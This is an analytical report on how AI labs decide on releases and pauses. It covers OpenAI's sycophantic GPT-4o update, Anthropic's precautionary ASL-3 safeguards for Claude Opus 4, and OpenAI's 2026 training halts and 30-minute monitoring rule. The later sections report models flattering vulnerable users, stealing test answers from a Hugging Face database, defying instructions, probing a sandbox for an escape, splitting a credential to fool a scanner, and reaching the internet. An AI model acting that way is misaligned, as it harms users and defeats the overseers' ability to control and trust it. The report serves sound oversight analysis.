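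A committee makes it harder for one person with a launch target to push a model through, and a member who objects may find allies. But each member can assume somebody else has checked the difficult part, and nobody feels personally responsible if the release goes wrong. An executive who decides alone can't share the blame, and so has a reason to be careful. At Meta, though, the Chief AI Officer oversees the testing, supervises the main safety adviser and approves the result. Meta also brings in reviewers as needed to give advice, whereas OpenAI's chief executive hears from a standing Safety Advisory Group.

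Meta's decisions are easier to trace to a person, at least for a model's risk rating, because Meta names two offices whose holders are publicly known, while Google names only a forum. If a model that the forum approved caused serious harm, an outsider could not tell who voted for it or whether there was a vote. Google could fix this without giving the decision to one executive, by having a named chair sign each approval and by recording any dissent.

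## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user metrics against testers' doubts

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, habitually telling users what they wanted to hear. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem before the launch, but the company gave more weight to the users who had tried the new version and liked it.

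OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of two accounts the company published within a week of the launch, describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) cites a user who said ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. The severe-risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not cover this kind of harm, so the company used its ordinary procedure for product updates to decide on the launch.

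### What changed in training

For each update, OpenAI staff take an existing model, train it on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

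For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The buttons are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user who gets praise for a weak business plan may press thumbs-up and discover months later that the plan was weak, and the training data will contain only the first reaction. OpenAI admits in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its earlier and shorter account, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

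The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Tests of one change at a time can't reveal this kind of effect, so it had to be caught in checks of the combined model.

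### What the checks showed

One of these checks was an A/B test, in which a company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No reported obstacle |
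| Expert spot checks | How the model came across to experienced staff | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It had tests for deception and for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but mostly used them to track progress. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

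OpenAI says it finally had to decide whether to withhold the update solely because of the testers' subjective objections, despite the good results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and said a week later that this had been "the wrong call". Neither account says who decided. The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the spot checks.

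### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. Four said that people in the A/B test preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return daily. The return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. OpenAI's own accounts mention "usage patterns" but not daily returns.

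The objections came from the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member said that HH had felt off, and that it did too much to keep conversations going and gave too much praise. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This doesn't fit easily with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if the testers discussed sycophancy with each other but mentioned only tone and style in their formal feedback. In that case, whoever made the decision may have received a weaker warning than the testers had given each other. If the decision-maker did learn what was said in the channel, OpenAI's account makes the objection sound vaguer than it was.

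Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the reporters that the company watches whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is a reasonable sign of usefulness, but nobody can tell a satisfied user from a dependent one by the return rate alone. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often.

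### A measured benefit and an unmeasured harm

A chatbot's average user rating can rise even when a new version harms some users. In an invented example, 10,000 people score a new version out of 10, and the old version averaged 7.0. Of these people, 9,900 enjoy the warmer tone and give it an average of 7.3. The other 100 are in a fragile state, and the chatbot encourages them in plans that will hurt them. If they realise this and give it a 2, the overall average still rises to about 7.25. If they enjoy the encouragement and give it a 9, their scores help raise the average to about 7.32. In both cases, the product manager sees a better score than before.

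The group at risk may be much smaller than one in a hundred. OpenAI later estimated, from conversations after August 2025, that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to affect an average. The 500 million people using ChatGPT each week in April would have included about 350,000.

The question was whether the testers' doubts justified holding back an update that had done well on everything the company measured. As at Thiokol, this put the burden of proof on people who had doubts but no numbers.

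There were reasonable arguments for launching. Testers' instincts are sometimes wrong, and ChatGPT would improve slowly if one person's unease could stop any update. OpenAI can also withdraw an update within days. But before deciding, staff could have given the old and new versions the same hundred bad ideas and counted how often each version praised them. This would probably have taken a few days, and it would have given the testers numerical evidence for or against their doubts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test as early as 2022.

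### The withdrawal, and the version that came back

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day, when Altman wrote on X that the update had improved the model's personality. Complaints started immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

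OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, this version was a March update called GG, which also had a sycophancy problem. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. It again accepted a behaviour problem in return for a measured benefit, this time after the problem had become public. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less inclined to validate whatever users said.

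The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. A crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. They are more relevant to the decision to keep GG.

### Whether the promises held

In its second account, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised:

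- tests for sycophancy in the launch process
- more weight for spot checks in the final decision
- in some cases, an early trial for users who volunteer
- an explanation of the known limitations of each update, however subtle

The models became less sycophantic. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Outside researchers also found improvements. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London judged GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. But some sycophancy remains. In a small informal test for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist gave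 ChatGPT opposite opinions about social media in separate conversations, and its opening answer moved slightly towards each one.

Commercial pressure also remained. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The goal didn't break any promise, but it gave staff a reason to favour updates that, like HH, bring people back each day.

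An update of 29 October 2026 was a more direct test of the promises. OpenAI made GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, briefer and less flattering, and launched the update despite worse results on factual accuracy, health and mental health. OpenAI reported in an addendum to the system card that the new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of its measures, though fewer than the model from August. According to Infobae, the score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and the score on its harder version fell from 27.2 to 22.8. Infobae also reports that the score on a mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68, a drop about three times the new version's standard error.

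By publishing these results, OpenAI largely kept its promise to explain known limitations, although it showed the factual errors only in a chart, without figures in the text. The decision to launch is harder to judge. OpenAI had promised to consider hallucination as a reason to block a launch, not to block every model that got slightly worse, and less flattery could be worth some loss of accuracy. But its release note contains no comparison showing how much the flattery had fallen, so outsiders couldn't check the benefit for which it accepted these measured harms. In 2025, the company had measured the benefit of its update but not the harm it accepted in return.

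In September 2026, OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. This is the clearest sign that a model's behaviour can now stop a release. Exceeding those limits is more dangerous than flattery, however, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced a similar refusal over a model's tone.

### The Model Spec as a way to settle conflicts in advance

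OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company launched HH. The Model Spec is a public document, first published in 2024, that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. According to The Decoder, the February 2025 version called for a model that acts as a firm sounding board and doesn't simply hand out praise.

Every rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, apply whatever a user or developer asks. Defaults apply until somebody changes them, and some are easier to change than others. The model may pick up a user's preferred tone from context, but it should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only if the user explicitly asks.

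OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the spec settles a conflict between warmth and honesty. The model should be polite, but it should not tell white lies that amount to sycophancy. A product manager who wants a friendlier chatbot and a safety researcher who wants an honest one therefore don't have to reargue the question with each update. The distinction between tone and truth also shows what was wrong with the training in April. A user who gives flattery a thumbs-up hasn't explicitly asked for less truthful answers, but the new reward signal could make the model less truthful with every user.

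Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group from several functions approves the final text. The company finds that real consensus is often possible once people write down a trade-off precisely. It also consulted outsiders, as it had promised in April 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, and OpenAI changed the Spec in some places where respondents disagreed with it.

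Agreeing on a rule doesn't help much if nobody tests whether models follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts that cover every policy section of the Spec, with another model grading the responses. GPT-4o complied with the Spec on 72 percent of them and GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent, but the drop amounts to about 12 prompts and could be chance. The prompts are short, everyday conversations, so they would probably miss sycophancy that builds up over weeks. Guo and Wolfe present the scores as a complement to the tests that inform release decisions, and they don't propose a pass mark.

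OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, the same day as the GPT-6 Luna update, and reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new text warns against optimising for immediate approval and against privately deciding what a user "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest thinking again but should leave the decision to the user. If a user has mentioned being a committed Democrat, the model should still give both sides of a Supreme Court ruling unless the user asks for a partisan view.

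The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. A slanted news summary is fairly easy to recognise as wrong, but it is much harder to say how a model should treat a lonely person who feels better after every agreeable answer and comes back each day for more.

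OpenAI also removed most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it argues that style should suit each user, judged from their feedback and context. This makes sense for length or formality, but heavy reliance on feedback also turned a friendlier tone into flattery in 2025. OpenAI has kept objectivity as a firmer rule, which a tester can cite when a new version seems too flattering. But the Spec covers how the model should behave, so the tester's right to stop the launch would have to come from somewhere else.

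## Claude Opus 4, May 2025: applying stricter safeguards when the tests are inconclusive

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) without having established that the model needed them. It had many test results but couldn't tell from them whether the model was dangerous. A month earlier, OpenAI had launched a GPT-4o update despite the doubts of some of its testers, who had no numbers to support them.

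The capability threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons, above all those that could have the largest consequences, such as a pandemic.

### Evidence that pointed both ways

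Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the trial that came closest to answering the question. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

The control group scored 25 percent on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Dividing the second score by the first gives an "uplift" of 2.53. Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 or less an acceptable risk and 5 or more a significant added risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic still judged the result too close to rule out the danger.

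The small groups make that judgment reasonable. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either way on both averages. If the control group's true average had been 22 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been about 2.9, above the threshold.

The trial could hardly have proved that the model was dangerous, either. The control group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic had an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, perfect plans would have fallen short of it too, at 0.75.

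Other tests gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Level of concern | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model as an agent | Under 50% rules out the danger, over 80% indicates it | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% | Beat experts on 17 |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, like the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
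| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Three days of questioning by Deloitte's biosecurity staff | No fixed level | Substantially more risk at some stages, but still critical errors |

Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessors on the 33 questions, which was a possible reason to keep the old safeguards, though Anthropic considers the grading of that test unreliable. But the model passed the upper bar on the first virology task, which supported applying the new safeguards, as did the trend across models. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. The trial results support his claim, since Sonnet 3.7's uplift was lower, at 1.53.

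### Who decided, and when

Under version 2.2 of the RSP, the policy then in force, Anthropic could keep the lighter safeguards only if staff showed that a model was far enough below the threshold. If they could not, Anthropic promised to act as though the model had crossed it. The company foresaw that it might do this for a substantial period with models that had not been shown to be close to the threshold.

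Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote a report that included the highest score any version of the model had reached during training. A second team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided to apply the stricter safeguards, a decision Anthropic called precautionary and provisional. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing the model.

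Anthropic had made much of the decision earlier. It explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that after launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put stronger protections on its next top model, whether or not tests showed that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready and to start learning from their faults.

So by May the two executives could choose ASL-3 without holding back the model. Had the safeguards not been ready, the policy would have required interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects. If those had failed, Anthropic would have had to keep Opus 4 off the market. It also promised to pause training of any comparable or more capable model until its security met the standard. Anthropic expected to rarely need restrictions as strong as withdrawing a model.

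### What ASL-3 added, and what it cost

The main new safeguard on users' conversations was a set of language-model classifiers that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons in real time. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer one dangerous question after another, because a novice building such a weapon would need help over weeks or months. It also added slower monitoring after the fact, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted customers with a legitimate need.

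Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. An employee who wants access to the weights must now give a reason and get a second person's approval. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, this limit means a thief would need a long time to copy them and would be easier to catch.

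All this had a price, which Anthropic has only partly disclosed:

- Wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic calls them inevitable but expects them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. One experiment shows the conflict. When staff retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). On a set of difficult biology questions, however, the share of harmless material that it blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. A biology student would notice that much more than most users.
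- Computing. Anthropic describes the extra load from the classifiers as "moderate" and gives no figure in its announcement.
- Engineering and staff. At the time, 5.2 percent of employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that the policy called for. Some changes to code needed additional reviews.

The burden of the safeguards didn't officially affect whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it did affect how strict ASL-3 would be. Anthropic considered whether the standard required it to block every possible route to a weapon. It decided that the burden of doing so would be out of proportion to the benefits, and settled for significant obstacles on the most likely routes. The safeguards also didn't cover the contractors' platforms until April 2026, a gap the two executives may not have known about.

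### Probability, loss and cost

A company that weighs such a choice can use a simple rule. It should act if

**p × L > C**

where p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss the safeguards would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the safeguards. Anthropic says that nobody can base an estimate of this risk on solid real-world statistics, so every number in the following example is invented.

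Suppose a model over the threshold would create a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $10 trillion of damage, and the safeguards would prevent half of these attacks. L is then $5 billion a year (0.001 × $10 trillion × 0.5). The safeguards cost $50 million a year if they are ready. If they aren't, the company must also delay the release, which brings the total cost for the year to $2 billion.

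| Probability that the model is over the threshold | Loss prevented (p × L) | Safeguards ready: $50 million | Safeguards and a delay: $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $25 million | Don't act | Don't act |
| 10% | $500 million | Act | Don't act |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | Act | Act |

When the safeguards are ready, the decision changes at a probability of 1 percent ($50 million ÷ $5 billion). Two experts could read the system card, reasonably estimate the probability at 0.5 percent and 10 percent, and reach opposite decisions. A trial with ten people per group can't show which estimate is right. Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't sure how uplift on paper translates into uplift in the real world.

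L is just as uncertain. If the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 100,000, L would fall to $50 million, and the safeguards would break even only if the model were certain to be over the threshold.

Anthropic avoided part of this problem by treating the model as though it had crossed the threshold until somebody showed otherwise, so it did not have to agree on a value for p. On the numbers above, its rule and the formula both favour cheap safeguards at any probability over 1 percent. But at 10 percent Anthropic couldn't have ruled the danger out, so its rule would have required it to delay release, while the formula favours going ahead.

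### OpenAI's precautionary "High" ratings

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web and with other software. The company treated the model as High for biological risk even though, according to its *ChatGPT agent system card*, it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which is how it defines High. In a post quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that this was the first model the company had given that rating.

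OpenAI's resulting safeguards resembled Anthropic's and included refusals, always-on classifiers, and a system that sends suspicious requests to experts for review. An OpenAI staff member quoted in Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it had "chosen" to be cautious, whereas Anthropic's policy had required caution.

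*Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), recommends the early High rating as a model for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, an online review of the system card, is more critical. It objects that OpenAI did not state whether it had put its High security controls in place, and that the standard is too vague for outsiders to check such a claim. A precautionary rating protects the public only if its safeguards work, and verifying them is much harder than announcing the rating.

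In February 2026 OpenAI extended the practice to cyberattacks when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. This was the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

The uncertainty should be smaller in cybersecurity, because testers can let a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in, while a biological test that ends with a written plan leaves out the laboratory work. But precautionary safeguards can interfere with more legitimate work in cybersecurity. Few customers need detailed help with dangerous viruses, but many programmers need to find flaws in software, and a safeguard that hinders attackers can easily hinder those programmers too. A High rating in cybersecurity also affects OpenAI's own staff under the framework's rule on large-scale internal use.

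### When precaution becomes routine

If a company treats every new model as dangerous, people learn little from its threshold. OpenAI justified its High rating for GPT-5 in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent. Meta reasoned the same way about Muse Spark in April 2026, and OpenAI later did so about Astra. Staff may also lose interest in running expensive tests if the company will apply the safeguards regardless of the results.

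Most of this criticism has a good answer. A new model is usually at least as capable as the one before, so a company that couldn't rule out the need for stricter safeguards on the old model has no reason to drop them for its successor. The threshold also still distinguished between models in May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but left it under the older ASL-2 safeguards, because its uplift was only 1.70 and its other results were weaker.

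The objection has more force at thresholds where acting would be expensive or awkward. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk that covered much of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The report gave the public useful information about the risk, but Anthropic had formally kept a threshold that it was finding harder and harder to apply.

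### Whether cheap caution proves anything

Anthropic did not have to give up much to be cautious in May 2025. The classifiers were ready, they covered a subject that few customers ask about, and the model went on sale. The company had also just removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered. A sceptic could therefore argue that the case shows only that Anthropic will take precautions that require little sacrifice, and that the real test would be whether it would delay a release when doing so hurt its business.

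But the safeguards cost Anthropic little in May because it had already paid for much of them. It started the work when its best model didn't need ASL-3 and nobody could be sure that the next one would. If it had waited for proof, it might have had to choose in May between delaying its model and releasing it with weaker protection. Anthropic's earlier decision to spend money on safeguards it might not need is better evidence of its caution than its decision to switch them on.

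The Opus 4 case still doesn't show what the two executives would have done if the classifiers had failed their final tests a week before the launch. The policy would have required them to find an equivalent safeguard or hold the model back. Anthropic never had to pause over Opus 4, and it dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Some people think the danger isn't real because models only provide information anyone could find with a search engine, a view Barak acknowledged in the post about ChatGPT agent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with practical work instead of written plans.

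The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the methods, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

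Only four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The difference is far too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. It also got further through almost every stage of the work. However, the models often gave wrong answers on the cloning task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

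Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made novices somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. The estimate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's uplift of 2.53, which measured the quality of a plan, but it suggests that AI helps considerably less with laboratory work than with planning.

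This result should lower an estimate of p for the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't settle the value. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants also weren't determined to do harm, and someone who was might spend a year on the work or have a skilled friend. The results apply to models that companies have since replaced with better ones.

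The results also came too late. Hong and colleagues started the trial the month after Anthropic released Opus 4 and published the results in February 2026, so Anthropic would have had to hold the model back for nine months to use them. If the results had persuaded an executive to lower p from 10 percent to 2 percent, the safeguards would, on the invented numbers, prevent an expected loss of $100 million a year. That is still twice their cost if they are ready, but only a twentieth of their cost if they delay the release.

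## OpenAI, July–November 2026: who can stop a training run

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of cyberattack skills broke into a database at Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. The database held answers to the test. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July.

The public had no access to the model versions involved, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, so a decision not to release them couldn't have prevented the breach. Someone would have had to stop the work while it was under way. Over the next four months, OpenAI halted or delayed training several times and changed its rules on who must stop a run and how quickly.

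### What OpenAI stopped

| Activity | Reason for stopping | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a model built for long tasks (disclosed 20 July) | The model got around its restrictions | Limited access, with new tests and monitoring |
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet (July) | The Hugging Face breach | Staff reviewed each job separately |
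| Astra work below the new security standard (7 August) | Astra might have Critical cyber abilities | Job by job, after security upgrades |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release (announced 18 August) | The breach and the evidence about Astra | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Too little evidence of how the model would behave | Still on hold on 18 August, while OpenAI trained on a smaller scale |
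| Training and internal use of the most capable models (20 September) | A model in training reached the internet | After 11 days, on 1 October |

OpenAI described the earliest of these stoppages in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff had been using a model designed to work alone for long periods, which had disproved a mathematical conjecture that spring. During one evaluation, they told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to publish results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox. In another task, it split a login credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

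OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. Staff quickly closed the model's GitHub submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts.

The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm looks false, so the person who wants the task finished decides whether to resume. When OpenAI replayed earlier episodes with the new safeguards on, it judged the actions the safeguards missed to be low in severity. One was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end, but it timed out. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises the company for taking the model offline but doesn't accept monitoring as a lasting solution for a model that tries to get around its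 restrictions whenever it can.

The August stoppages had two grounds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, which gave the company a reason to pause Astra work. OpenAI explained the hold on the largest run in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework and was training on a smaller scale first to gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

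OpenAI writes "we" throughout that announcement and names no person or committee that ordered the pauses. Readers can't tell whether safety staff forced the chief executive to pause or he chose to. This matters because a pause that depends on the chief executive's willingness is less reliable than one somebody else can impose.

The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. The delays also affected safety research, which needs the same models, so OpenAI moved that work into the upgraded environments first. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argues that even more researchers would have left if OpenAI had refused to pause. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns.

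### The 30-minute rule

Before the breach, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs. It did not monitor every training run or other job in which a model used tools. The August rules require OpenAI to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. For Astra, the rules require monitoring whenever the model is used with tools.

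Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it generates. They pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system first detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

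The new rule requires the people who want to continue a run to prove that nothing is wrong, and if the evidence is unclear after half an hour, the run stops. Without such a rule, a run continues until somebody makes a convincing case for stopping it. Thiokol's engineers would have won their argument under a rule like this. The rule also protects the person on duty, who doesn't have to be right about the danger to justify interrupting an expensive run.

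OpenAI doesn't specify whether one of the three teams can pause a run alone if the others object. Its rule also uses "expected to", which is weaker than "must". Press accounts differ on what happens at the deadline. In August, Fortune (2026) described a pause that staff carry out. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) described one that happens automatically if nobody resolves the alert. The later article also reported that Anthropic, which paused some of its own training that summer, had built a similar tool.

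Together, the two limits allow a model up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause, about as long as the model built for long tasks took to find a way out to GitHub.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes 20 percent extra computing, so monitoring models that occupy 10,000 chips would take the equivalent of another 2,000. The amount varies a good deal between jobs. A spokesperson said the company wouldn't pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

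The 20 percent doesn't include the disruption from false alarms, when staff may have to stop a healthy run because they can't clear an alert in time. A less sensitive monitor would interrupt less work but miss more real problems. The monitors also rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which research by Anthropic and others has shown isn't always an accurate account of its motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions.

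### Two and a half hours on 20 September

A month after OpenAI announced the rule, a research model in training reached an outside chatbot through an error in the set-up of DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses. Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026) gives a timeline that other outlets took from OpenAI's incident report. The chatbot first replied at 9:50. The monitoring system issued its highest-priority alert at 10:02, a person confirmed it at 10:05, and staff stopped the run by hand at 12:34.

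| Step | OpenAI's limit or target | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| From the problem to an alert | 30 minutes after the system picks up a concern | 12 minutes after the first outside reply |
| From the alert to human confirmation | None given | 3 minutes |
| From the alert to a pause | 30 minutes, unless staff show it is false | 152 minutes |
| From a stop order to the last output | 35 seconds at most, under a system announced in November | Not yet announced |

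The detection worked well, and somebody had confirmed the alert by 10:05. Under the rule, the run should have stopped by 10:32 even without confirmation. OpenAI acknowledged that the automatic shutdown it expected did not happen, and that there was confusion over whether to stop the run. When three teams receive the same page and all are expected to act, each may assume that another has the authority to stop the run or has already stopped it. A named duty officer would have removed that doubt.

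Staff can have a defensible reason to let such a run continue for a while, since they may learn how the model got out and what it uses the internet for. But they could have studied the recorded activity after stopping the run.

After the incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments, which revealed previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, these let agents escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they should have been isolated from. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the finding was also a warning for other companies.

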